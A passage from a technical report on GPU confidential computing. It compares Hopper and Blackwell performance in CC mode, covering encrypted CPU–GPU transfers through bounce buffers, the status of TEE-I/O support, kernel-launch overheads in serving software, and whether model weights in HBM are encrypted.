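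Safe direct access therefore needs circuits in both the CPU and the GPU that authenticate and encrypt the link, plus some way to stop the host from changing the GPU's settings after the CVM has checked them. Nvidia offers this only for Blackwell. Yang and colleagues conclude that TEE-I/O on the H100 would require replacing hardware. New firmware cannot add direct access to Hopper, although better software can speed up transfers through bounce buffers.

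The detour also breaks some programs. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, programs cannot use the CUDA calls that register existing CPU memory for direct access by the GPU. Nor can they copy data between CPU memory and CUDA arrays, a special layout used for images, because the secure copy might have to rearrange the data. Nvidia's own image-processing library, NPP, may fail because it relies on pinned memory. Direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory do not work either.

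Protected PCIe cannot rotate its keys. Nvidia warns that the application crashes if the copy engines run out of initialisation vectors before a user restarts the CVM.

### How fast the bounce buffer is

Yang and colleagues measured at most 3.03 gigabytes per second between CPU and GPU on their H100. One core of their Xeon processor could encrypt 3.36 gigabytes per second with AES-GCM, so encryption explains nearly all of the limit. The fastest other algorithm they tested, GHASH, reached 8.9 gigabytes per second, but it only computes a tag and leaves the data readable, so it can't hide weights.

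Asad and Grunseid's newer Xeon encrypted up to 13.9 gigabytes per second on one core, four times as fast as the CPU Yang and colleagues tested. Some of the gain came from clock speed, because Yang and colleagues had fixed theirs at 2.1 gigahertz to get stable results, and wider vector instructions probably account for much of the rest. Since the gain came from the CPU and its software, a Hopper GPU paired with a newer CPU should also benefit.

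The path on the B200 reached about 10 gigabytes per second, or 72 per cent of what the core could encrypt, but small transfers did much worse.

| Size of one transfer | Speed, B200 in CC mode |
|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s |

For the largest transfers, the core spent 77 per cent of its time on cryptography. At an encryption speed of 13.9 gigabytes per second, that is enough for 10.7 gigabytes per second, which is consistent with the slightly lower speed measured. For small transfers, each call to the encryption code adds a fixed overhead of 3 to 6 microseconds.

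More CPU threads did not help. One thread and four threads both sent 10.2 gigabytes per second to the GPU, while sixteen sent only 5.4 because they interfered with one another. Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU has one encrypted session and that the driver ties it to a single core. They describe this as a property of the current implementation. AES-GCM does not require it, since separate cores can encrypt separate blocks, each with its own initialization vector and tag. The H100 even has separate keys for each of its eight copy engines. Nvidia could probably spread the work over several cores with a driver update, for Hopper as well as Blackwell, but this would use more CPU time. At 10 gigabytes per second per core, matching the unencrypted speed would take about five cores per GPU, or about forty in an eight-GPU server.

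### Two figures that disagree

Elsewhere in the same study, Asad and Grunseid report that data moves from the CPU to a B200 at 3.5 gigabytes per second in CC mode and 51.6 without it. They do not reconcile the 3.5 figure, which implies a fifteenfold slowdown, with their figure of 10 gigabytes per second, which implies a fivefold one.

The likeliest explanation is the kind of memory involved. Programs that want speed usually ask for pinned memory, which the operating system promises not to move, so that a device can read it directly. Ordinary, pageable memory needs an extra copy. Verma and Drean compared the two on a B300:

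| CPU memory | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Pageable | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

The test that measured 51.6 gigabytes per second without CC mode almost certainly requested pinned memory, since pageable memory came nowhere near that speed here. Its 3.5 gigabytes per second in CC mode is just below Verma and Drean's range for pinned memory in that mode, and 10 is within the range. Transfer size may also explain part of the difference, since throughput in Asad and Grunseid's own table passes 3.5 gigabytes per second somewhere between 64 and 256 kilobytes. The sustained 10 is the better guide to loading weights, which move in bulk.

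Verma and Drean's 15.0 gigabytes per second for pageable memory is faster than the 13.9 that Asad and Grunseid give as the ceiling for one core. Verma and Drean used a different server, which may have faster cores, so the ceiling applies to one processor and one version of the software.

It is less clear why pinned memory, normally the faster kind, becomes the slower one in CC mode. Verma and Drean leave the question to Nvidia and guess that nobody has optimised the pinned path for CC mode. On the H100, Yang and colleagues had found that Nvidia's profiler labelled some copies from pinned memory as "Managed", the label for unified virtual memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU on demand. A program that asks for pinned memory in CC mode apparently gets this paging system instead, with encryption on every page. In their tests both kinds of memory ran at the same speed, perhaps because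 encryption was then so slow that it hid the delay from paging.

The fix is a small change to the application. Nvidia replaced some pinned memory with pageable memory for CC mode in TensorRT-LLM, its serving software.

### Loading 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 140 gigabytes, which fits in a single B200. Dividing that size by the measured speeds gives the time to move the model from CPU memory to the GPU. The last row is only for comparison, because the model would not fit in one H100.

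| Speed | What the speed represents | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s | B200, CC mode off | 2.7 s |
| 15.0 GB/s | B300, pageable memory, CC mode on | 9.3 s |
| 13.9 GB/s | Limit of one encrypting core | 10.1 s |
| 10 GB/s | B200, measured in bulk, CC mode on | 14 s |
| 3.5 GB/s | B200, the lower figure, CC mode on | 40 s |
| 3.03 GB/s | H100, CC mode on | 46 s |

Even in the worst case, the transfer takes under a minute, and an operator does it only when a server starts or changes models. Several GPUs can load in parallel because each has its own encrypting core. A terabyte split over eight B200s would take 12.5 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second each, if the CVM could supply data that fast, which it often can't. Yang and colleagues' server had a SATA disk, which reads at roughly half a gigabyte per second, so fetching 140 gigabytes from it would take more than four minutes with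 or without CC mode.

After loading, the weights stay in HBM, and only a few kilobytes per token cross between the CPU and GPU, with some control data going in and the chosen token coming out. At the slowest speed in Asad and Grunseid's table, 4 kilobytes take about 31 microseconds. In one of their single-GPU tests a token took 12.7 milliseconds, so the transfer would add about 0.25%. The CPU can lose more time waiting for the transfer than the transfer takes, but software can hide that wait.

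### Workloads that keep crossing

Transfer speed matters more when a server offloads, keeping part of its working data in CPU memory because the GPU has no room. Servers commonly offload the key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far that saves the model from reprocessing it for every token. If a 5-gigabyte cache is moved out while the user is away, bringing it back takes about 0.1 seconds with CC mode off. With CC mode on, it takes about 0.5 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second or 1.4 seconds at 3.5 gigabytes per second. The user has to wait for this transfer each time.

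Streaming the weights is worse. If each token requires moving 20 gigabytes of weights to the GPU, the transfer alone takes 2 seconds per token at an encrypted rate of 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 0.4 seconds unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid advise against both practices in CC mode, and against running a mixture-of-experts model with some of its experts on the CPU.

Programs that use unified virtual memory slow down most in CC mode, because it moves pages whenever the GPU touches data that is still in CPU memory. Yang and colleagues timed the computation in a set of standard GPU programs on the H100. Programs that copied their data beforehand ran 0.48 per cent slower in CC mode. With unified memory, the slowdown averaged 5.29 times with CC mode off and 189 times with it on, and one image-filtering program took about 164,000 times as long. Developers porting software to CC mode should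 check for unified memory early.

Training on small examples falls in between. In the same study, six image-recognition models lost an average of 24 per cent of their training throughput with 64 images per batch, and 7.3 per cent with 1,024. Because each image has the same number of bytes in either case, larger batches must have helped by replacing many small transfers and commands with fewer large ones, and by giving the GPU more work between them.

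### The same block under TEE-I/O

TEE-I/O lets the GPU access a CVM's private memory using two parts of the PCIe standard. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the link in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how the CVM admits a device to its trusted boundary.

The link needs keys, and the host's operating system must not install them because the CVM does not trust it. Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, explains that a TEE Security Manager, a trusted component on the CPU side, does this instead. On AMD servers, the manager is firmware in a separate security processor. On Intel servers, it is the TDX module, a small piece of software running in a protected mode of the CPU. The CVM can later use this manager to verify the device, but the verification would be meaningless if the host had set the keys.

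Before the block of weights can move, the server goes through a set-up sequence:

1. The security manager opens an SPDM session with its counterpart in the GPU's firmware and obtains the GPU's certificates, which establish the device's identity.
2. It installs IDE keys at both ends of the link, in the CPU's PCIe port and in the GPU. On an AMD server the administrator triggers this with one command, and the system's device listing then marks the link as secure, according to the patch series *[PATCH kernel v2 0/5] PCI/TSM*.
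3. The CVM starts with the GPU attached in the ordinary way. It then asks the host to bind the GPU to it securely, as Wu and Xu, in *[RFC PATCH 19/30] vfio/pci*, describe for Intel's design. The GPU enters a locked state, in which its configuration must not change.
4. The CVM examines the GPU's certificates, measurements and a report on its interface. If they are acceptable, it accepts the device, and the GPU moves to the running state.

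The host relays the CVM's messages in the last step. The Linux kernel (2025) treats them as opaque. According to its change log, the host kernel must do so because it is outside the CVM's trusted boundary. The host can refuse to deliver a message, but that only denies service.

The program can now leave the block in private memory and give the GPU its address. A copy engine requests the block, and the CPU allows the request because it comes over the protected link from a device that this CVM has accepted. The memory controller decrypts the block with the CVM's key, the PCIe port encrypts it again with the link key, and the GPU's port decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. No CPU core does any cryptography, and no copy goes into shared memory.

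Nertney and Mandakolathur expect TEE-I/O to be faster than the bounce buffer but give no figure. Its bandwidth should come close to that of an ordinary server, because circuits at both ends of the link encrypt the data at the speed of the link.

A PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU needs no special support to carry bounce-buffer traffic, because the data stays encrypted from the driver in the CVM to the copy engine in the GPU. IDE works at the link level, so the switch has to support it too. Many eight-GPU servers have such switches. The CPU and GPU specifications don't show whether the switches support IDE, so a buyer has to ask the server's maker.

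### What was available in 2026

Nvidia markets Blackwell as the first GPU capable of TEE-I/O, but its August 2025 white paper is inconsistent about whether the feature can be used yet. One section describes TDISP and IDE as an alternative to bounce buffers, given a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, while according to a later passage inline encryption can be used "in the future". Driver release notes from the same month list B200 support only "with a Bounce Buffer".

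Ten months later, little had changed for users. Asad and Grunseid ran driver 595 on a Xeon 6 server and described TDISP support as "not yet shipping on this stack". Verma and Drean ran the same driver on their B300s, also with bounce buffers, and said that the fix still needed support elsewhere, for instance in the Linux kernel.

Linux support matters for TEE-I/O because Linux usually runs both on the host and inside the CVM. Its developers planned the work in four phases, listed in Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*: link encryption on the host, the lock and accept steps, secure direct memory access, and device attestation. A CVM that can accept a GPU but cannot check its certificates gains little protection against a hostile host, so TEE-I/O needs all four phases before it is much use to a model's owner.

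AMD is ahead. Williams's December 2025 request to merge code into Linux 6.19 contained the common foundations and link encryption for AMD's version, SEV-TIO. Developers from several chip companies had agreed on the foundations, but only AMD's implementation was ready to merge. Kardashevskiy posted patches for the lock and accept steps in February 2026. With them, an administrator inside the CVM locks the device by writing to one control file, accepts it by writing to another, and then loads the driver. The patches also stop Linux from forcing such a device's traffic through SWIOTLB.

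Intel's version, TDX Connect, is at an earlier stage. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM* posted patches for link encryption in March and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". Developers were still discussing one of those patches on the kernel mailing list in July. The biggest of Intel's TDX changes for Linux 7.2, as summarised by Hansen (2026), in *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, was the ability to update the TDX module without rebooting the server, which will help operators install security fixes but does not connect a GPU.

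The fifth test version of Linux 7.2, from mid-2026, shows most clearly how far the merged code had come. Its central file for this work had not changed since November 2025. The code can encrypt links and has the beginnings of device assignment, but the change log describes the CVM's side as placeholders. Developers may have merged more in the autumn. Around October, Intel was still presenting trusted I/O as an addition to its confidential computing line, judging by Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

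A large cloud company with good kernel engineers doesn't have to wait for the official Linux kernel. Nvidia's August 2025 release required a vendor's modified kernel on TDX hosts, and AMD publishes its unmerged SEV-TIO code, so the company could assemble the host and the CVM from such parts. But it could not write Nvidia's driver and firmware, so Nvidia's schedule may matter as much as Linux's. An ordinary buyer in late 2026 can reasonably assume that a Blackwell server will use bounce buffers, and that TEE-I/O will arrive first on particular combinations of CPU, switch and driver that Nvidia has tested.

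### The flaws in IDE

In December 2025 PCI-SIG, the industry group that publishes the PCIe standard, disclosed three flaws in IDE (CVE-2025-9612, CVE-2025-9613 and CVE-2025-9614). They may let an attacker on the link reorder packets without detection, or get the receiver to accept stale or misdirected data after a timeout or a change of keys.

An attacker needs physical or similarly low-level access to the link to exploit the flaws, which is partly why they were rated low severity. That rating fits a guarded data centre better than a customer's own building. The flaws do not expose the encryption keys, so a recording of weights crossing the link should stay unreadable. The more direct danger is that an attacker could feed wrong data to the GPU or the CVM, although PCI-SIG also listed information disclosure as a possible result.

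Intel and AMD named Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 processors, the kinds of CPU a Blackwell server is likely to contain, among the affected products. But the flaws do not expose the server's weights as long as it uses bounce buffers, because bounce buffers do not rely on IDE.

That changes when an operator turns on TEE-I/O. A flaw at either end of the link is then enough to expose the weights, so a secure GPU would not protect them from an unpatched CPU. PCI-SIG told manufacturers to follow corrected guidance, and operators have to install the resulting firmware. TEE-I/O is arriving slowly, so operators have time to do this before Blackwell's users depend on the link.

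## The delay on each command sent to the GPU, and how software removed most of it

Once a model's weights are in GPU memory, little data passes between the CPU and the GPU, but the CPU still directs the work by launching kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU. In CC mode, every launch crosses an encrypted channel and takes several times as long. One step of a language model can need hundreds of launches, and a serving program not adapted to CC mode can lose more than a third of its throughput. On a single GPU, changes to the program have cut that loss to about 1 per cent.

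### What one launch costs

On an ordinary server, the CPU writes commands into a queue in main memory and the GPU reads them from there. In CC mode, Nvidia's driver encrypts and signs the command buffers and the kernels before they cross the PCIe bus. Nvidia described this for the H100 in 2023, and Blackwell also encrypts its commands.

Asad and Grunseid timed launches on a B200 using a small test program without serving software. A launch took 3.45 microseconds with CC mode off and 15.7 with it on, about 12 microseconds more. Waiting for the GPU to finish took 1.62 microseconds with CC mode off and 1.67 with it on, so the delay comes from submitting the command. With all eight GPUs in one CVM, a launch took about 31 microseconds.

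Verma and Drean found a similar slowdown on a B300, where CC mode increased launch time 3.5 times, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. On Hopper, launches took only about twice as long in CC mode. They also found that the overhead doubled on Blackwell with several GPUs instead of one, but stayed roughly the same on Hopper.

Researchers disagree about what causes most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the encrypted path to the GPU System Processor. Yang and colleagues found that launches on an H100 took 1.42 times as long on average in CC mode, and 5.31 times as long in the worst program. They recorded the chain of function calls behind a single launch, which was about 52 calls deep in CC mode and 37 without it. Some of the extra calls allocated a bounce buffer and converted private memory to shared memory, which forces the CVM to pause and call the host. Verma and Drean also found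 that most of the delay came from set-up before the encryption. If they and Yang's team are right, Nvidia could probably shorten the delay with a driver that does less set-up for each launch.

### A step with about 185 launches

A language model writes its answer in decode steps, each of which produces one token for every request in the batch. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on one B200 with the serving program vLLM and eight requests at a time. Throughput fell from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179 in CC mode. At eight tokens per step, each step took 4.51 milliseconds with CC mode off and 6.79 milliseconds with it on. The difference of about 2.3 milliseconds corresponds to some 185 launches at about 12 microseconds each.

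They present this as confirmation that launches explain the whole slowdown. However, they got the figure of 185 by dividing the measured difference by the delay, and they report no independent count. The figure is plausible, because their synthetic model of a similar size makes 181 launches per step. But any other delay in the step would also have raised the figure.

The delay per step is roughly fixed, so it matters less when each step does more work. CC mode made each step about 50 per cent longer with a batch of eight requests, and Asad and Grunseid project an increase of about 15 per cent for the larger batches on a busy server.

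### Recording the step as a CUDA graph

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of launches that the CPU can start with a single command. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) explains that graphs save time even without CC mode because the CPU no longer repeats the same function calls and commands for every kernel. In CC mode, a graph also avoids most of the encrypted launches.

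Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with their synthetic model, which has 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and a final output layer.

| One synthetic decode step | CC mode off | CC mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| Everything in one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

The graph cut the time by 5 per cent with CC mode off and by 59 per cent with it on. Multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds can underestimate the time CC mode adds. For the top row, that estimate is 2.2 milliseconds, but CC mode added 3.7, or about 20 microseconds per launch.

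Real serving programs do not reach 1.04 times, because they cannot record a whole step. vLLM breaks its graphs at every attention layer, so many launches remain. In the Qwen3.5-9B test, CC mode made decoding 1.50 times as slow with these partial graphs and 1.94 times as slow without any. Verma and Drean found that turning graphs off in vLLM added 25 to 35 percentage points of overhead. Some users must run without graphs, such as researchers who study a model's internal activations with tools that require separate launches.

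### The copy that held up the next step

At the end of each step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the CPU, only about 512 bytes for a batch of 128 requests. Serving programs normally start this copy in the background and prepare the next step while it runs, so the GPU hardly has to wait. In CC mode the copy has to go through a bounce buffer, and the function that starts it, which should return at once, blocks the program until the copy is complete. During that time the scheduler, the part of the program that launches the next step, can't run, and the GPU is idle.

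Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on one B200 running Qwen3-8B with the released version of SGLang. CC mode cut throughput by 34.4 per cent with 16 simultaneous requests. With 64, throughput fell by 38.9 per cent, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74 to 57 per cent. Power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts, as expected when a GPU spends more time waiting.

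The remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread, which waits for the data while the scheduler carries on. This does not weaken the protection, because the same data crosses the bus under the same encryption. Nvidia lists the change among its optimisations for SGLang, and its own TensorRT-LLM also uses a worker thread for the copy.

With the worker thread and other patches, Asad and Grunseid found almost no loss for Qwen2.5-72B on one B200, between −0.2 and +0.6 per cent for up to 32 simultaneous requests. Over ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 per cent and the worst was 6.5 per cent. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier losses of 34 to 39 per cent, because a 72-billion-parameter model takes longer over each step than an 8-billion-parameter one, so the same delay slows it less. A better before-and-after figure is the time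 per token on a single GPU, which the patches reduced from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid say this matches the speed without CC mode. They do not name the model, but Qwen3-8B took 5.48 milliseconds without CC mode in their other test.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, reached a similar result in a different way. They work at Phala, a company that sells confidential AI hosting, and tested vLLM on a B300 with a 27-billion-parameter model. CC mode cut throughput by 21.5 per cent at vLLM's default settings. When they used a command-line option to stop vLLM from overlapping its steps, the loss fell to 1.2 per cent compared with the same setting without CC mode. However, the option slowed the server by 8 per cent even with CC mode off, so the confidential server was still 9 per cent slower than the fastest configuration without CC mode.

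A worker thread avoids part of that delay. With 512 simultaneous requests, Yin and Wang's version raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 without CC mode. This closed about half of the gap and brought the server to 92 per cent of normal throughput, although they describe it as closing up to 92 per cent of the gap. The B300 result comes from a single run, because they had to return the hardware before they could repeat it.

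### Launches or copies?

Yin and Wang reject the idea that launches cause the slowdown. In their profile of vLLM, 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU accounted for nearly all of it, averaging 1.39 milliseconds each in CC mode and 0.03 milliseconds without it. But a profiler also counts the time a function spends waiting for other work. Yin and Wang gained nothing by reusing memory for these copies instead of allocating new memory, and only the change of schedule made a large difference. So the copies were probably slow because they were waiting behind other transfers.

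Their test does show that launch delays add little time on a busy server. With overlap turned off, CC mode added just 0.36 milliseconds to the time per token, about as much as 30 launches at 12 microseconds each. Yang and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that the CPU can send new commands while the GPU is busy with earlier ones, so a slow launch doesn't slow the GPU as long as it has work queued up. Kernels run longer with 128 requests in a batch, which keeps the queue full, but with eight requests they are short and the GPU can run out of work.

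Launch delay is thus mainly a problem for small models, small batches and programs that do not use graphs. The blocked copy affects any program designed to overlap its steps, however busy the server is. Speculative decoding, in which a server predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them, has higher overhead because it needs more exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26 per cent to about 70 per cent.

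### What the Hopper benchmarks measured

The best-known Hopper figures are much lower than 34 to 39 per cent. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported an overhead below 7 per cent for most typical queries. Most of the team, including Yin, worked at Phala. The team measured tokens per second for three models on one H100 and one H200, using vLLM 0.5.4 and prompts from a collection of real conversations, with one request at a time.

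| Model | Loss on H100 | Loss on H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits | −0.1% | 2.3% |

The near-zero loss for the largest model is weak evidence that CC mode adds little delay, because the model was already so slow. It ran at only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or 0.4 seconds per token, probably because of the method used to compress it. CC mode added about 0.56 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter model. The same delay would lengthen a 0.4-second step by 0.14 per cent, which is too little to detect.

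The headline also leaves out the delay before an answer starts. On the H100, the time to the first token grew by 19 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 18 per cent for Phi-3, but this added only 5 to 8 milliseconds, which a user would not notice.

Academic measurements from 2025 are less favourable for small batches. Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on an H100 and took the median of three runs. According to their published ratios, CC mode reduced vLLM's throughput by about 12 per cent with one request and 128 tokens, and by 14 per cent when they compressed the model to 4 bits. With 128 requests and 1,024 tokens, the uncompressed model had no measurable loss. Their CPU's low clock speed would make launches slower than on many servers.

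*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference, with an H100 delivering 45 to 70 per cent more throughput without CC mode. But the GPU had to swap three models in and out of memory throughout each 20-minute run, so the test mostly measured how long weights take to load through the bounce buffer.

Newer tests on Hopper show larger losses than the 2024 benchmark. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla subsidiary, tested Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. They report throughput gaps of 11.5 to 21.1 per cent of the confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the loss is between 10 and 17 per cent.

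Their latency results need more caution. In one test they sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, although in another it could complete only about 1.5 per second. If the requests in both tests were of similar length, a queue must have built up, and the 22 per cent increase in time to the first token mostly reflects the queue growing faster in CC mode. Wang and colleagues do not name the serving program, and they do not identify the cause of the loss because they did no low-level profiling.

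The rise since 2024 is plausibly due to improvements in ordinary serving programs. A program that overlaps its steps runs faster without CC mode, so it slows down more when CC mode prevents the overlap. On an H200, Yin and Wang found that overlapping made vLLM 10 per cent faster without CC mode and no faster with it.

Software could hide some of Hopper's delays early on. *PipeLLM* (2024) predicts which data the GPU will request next and encrypts it in advance, so the GPU does not have to wait for the CPU. It kept the throughput loss on an H100 below 19.6 per cent for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters.

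### Nvidia's figure of 98 per cent

Nvidia's 2026 post on Blackwell says that confidential inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its table gives results for Qwen3.5 on a B300 server, with all answers 1,024 tokens long.

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput loss, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
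| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen results reach 98 per cent, and one of them is 99, so "up to" 98 per cent is an odd description. The average loss is 3.9 per cent, or 4.9 per cent for the shorter prompts and 2.8 for the longer ones. For a buyer's planning, 96 per cent fits Nvidia's own data better than 98.

The test conditions also favoured CC mode. Nvidia used a patched SGLang, including the worker thread and the corrected timing in FlashInfer, and a large model that gives each GPU plenty to compute. The baseline ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which is meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs. Leaving it out isolates the effect of encryption, but a customer whose server uses the option outside CC mode would lose more performance by switching than the table shows.

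The post lists time to first token among the metrics Nvidia collected, but the table omits it. Asad and Grunseid measured it on one B200 with a 120-billion-parameter model and full graphs, and found it 4 to 10 per cent longer in CC mode.

### How much of the improvement is silicon

In Yang and colleagues' tests on the H100, CC mode barely slowed computation inside the GPU, and Yin and Wang measured a 0.2 per cent loss for matrix multiplication on a B300. Blackwell's new circuits let a model run across several GPUs over encrypted links, but none of these studies shows that the circuits shorten a launch or the copy that returns a token.

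None of the studies compares GPUs with everything else held constant. Yin and Wang come closest, testing the same 27-billion-parameter model on an H200 and a B300, each with CC mode on and off.

| GPU and vLLM setting | CC mode off | CC mode on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, overlapping steps (default) | 3,497 tokens/s | 3,106 tokens/s | 11.2% |
| H200, no overlap | 3,174 tokens/s | 3,133 tokens/s | 1.3% |
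| B300, overlapping steps (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s | 21.5% |
| B300, no overlap | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s | 1.2% |

The servers and possibly the versions of vLLM differed, and each figure comes from a single run. Even so, the choice of schedule changes the loss by a factor of nine on the H200 and eighteen on the B300, and the difference between the GPUs disappears once the program stops overlapping its steps.

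With default settings, Blackwell does worse than Hopper. Yin and Wang attribute this to Blackwell's speed, since a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter step, but that accounts for only part of the difference. On the H200, CC mode added 36 microseconds per token. The same delay on the B300 would have caused a loss of 14 per cent, but the measured loss was 21.5 per cent, because CC mode added about 61 microseconds. Blackwell's slower launches and differences in software may explain some of the rest.

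Verma and Drean also found larger losses on Blackwell than on Hopper, 25 to 30 per cent against about 14 per cent, on fully loaded servers with unpatched vLLM. Both machines used the same Nvidia driver, but they had different CPUs, which may have affected the result, and ran slightly different versions of vLLM for the Gemma model. On the evidence so far, Blackwell's "nearly identical" speed on a single GPU comes from patched software and from workloads with enough computation to hide the delays. Hopper can benefit from the same changes, as Yin and Wang's worker thread raised confidential throughput on an H200 by 6 to 7 per cent.

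Operators can make these changes without new hardware or firmware, but in June 2026 they still had to seek them out. Asad and Grunseid found that the released versions of the main serving programs did not yet include the worker thread by default. Shortening the underlying launch delay is up to Nvidia, and Verma and Drean expect that it can do so.

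## Model weights in GPU memory

On Hopper GPUs, a model's weights stay unencrypted in HBM while the model runs, and the best evidence indicates that the same is true of the B200 and B300. Access controls keep the host's software out of this memory, and the chip's packaging makes it hard to reach with a probe. Nvidia reports encrypting GPU memory only on the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package.

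### Plaintext in memory, and what guards it

On Hopper, code and data must be plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. Gu and colleagues conclude that this is necessary, but a GPU could keep them encrypted in memory if it had an encryption engine between its cores and its memory. Intel's and AMD's CPUs similarly decrypt a CVM's data only as it enters the processor.

An engine that encrypted HBM would have to be very fast. A dense language model uses all its weights to generate each token, and the GPU reads them from HBM each time because its caches are far too small to hold them. An H100 can read more than 3 terabytes per second from HBM, about a thousand times the speed Yang and colleagues measured between CPU and GPU in CC mode. Nvidia left HBM unencrypted on the H100, so this speed is the same with CC mode on. The company reasoned that common physical tools such as interposers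 cannot reach memory inside the package.

The compute protected region guards the weights in GPU memory. Nvidia adapted it from an older feature for playing films, which keeps decrypted video frames in a restricted part of GPU memory and lets only the display engine send them out. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, Nvidia used the same idea for a partial confidential mode that hid data but not code and did not prevent tampering with either. Full protection required hardware introduced with Hopper.

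Access control and memory encryption stop different attackers. The firewall blocks an administrator who tries to read HBM over PCIe, but not an attacker who probes the memory wiring. Encryption would protect against probing, but it would not stop a malicious program already running on the GPU, because the hardware decrypts data for any program with access to it.

### Does Blackwell encrypt HBM?

Published accounts disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) state in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, introduced encryption for both HBM and NVLink. Nine months later, Verma and Drean wrote that CC mode encrypts the CPU's memory, the PCIe link and, from Blackwell on, NVLink, but that HBM stays in plaintext on both Hopper and Blackwell.

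Verma and Drean are very probably right. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, give no source for their claim about the B100's memory, and they could not test it because no cloud provider then offered the B100 with CC mode. They took their GPU measurements on a rented H100, whose HBM they correctly describe as unencrypted. Verma and Drean ran CC mode on B300s but did not examine the memory itself, and speed tests can't easily settle the question. Yin and Wang measured a 0.2 per cent loss on a B300 using matrix multiplication, which spends most of its time on arithmetic and could hide a small slowdown in memory.

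Nvidia's own documents are better evidence. Neither Nertney and Mandakolathur nor the company's 2026 post on Blackwell mentions HBM encryption, although both present encrypted NVLink as a feature of the new GPUs. The most telling comparison is in the August 2025 release notes, where Nvidia describes the single-GPU modes of the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 in nearly the same words but says only of the RTX PRO 6000 that it encrypts transactions with external memory.

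This is inferred from the lack of any mention of HBM encryption on the B200 or B300 in these documents, none of which explicitly rules it out. But Nvidia sells these GPUs partly on their security and would have good reason to advertise memory encryption. A buyer should assume that the weights are in plaintext unless Nvidia confirms otherwise in writing.

The security boundary that fits Nvidia's design is the package, the sealed housing that holds the processor and its memory. Verma and Drean instead write that CC mode assumes an attacker can read anything outside the die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor. HBM is made of separate dies, so by that rule it would need encryption too.

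### Chips on the board and stacks in the package

The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR, the type of memory found on ordinary graphics cards. Its memory chips sit around the GPU on the circuit board, and the wires connecting them to the GPU run through the board. An attacker could attach a probe to those wires, or lift a memory chip and place an interposer underneath it. Either attack requires specialised equipment but no tampering with the processor itself.

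HBM consists of stacks of memory dies, with vertical wires through the silicon connecting the dies in each stack. Thousands of very short wires link the stacks to the processor, and none of them leaves the package.

Nvidia therefore encrypts GPU memory where the wiring is exposed, but its release notes describe the feature in only one sentence and don't specify whether the GPU also checks that stored data has not changed. Without that check, someone with a probe could corrupt the ciphertext or put back an old block, and the GPU would compute with the result. Such tampering threatens the correctness of the model's answers more directly than the secrecy of its weights.

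An attacker who can open a chip package and tap the memory wiring would get only ciphertext from an RTX PRO 6000, but would get the weights from the much more powerful B300. A cautious owner of a small model might therefore prefer the RTX PRO 6000, although Nvidia's release notes allow only one per CVM.

### What a direct attack on HBM would take

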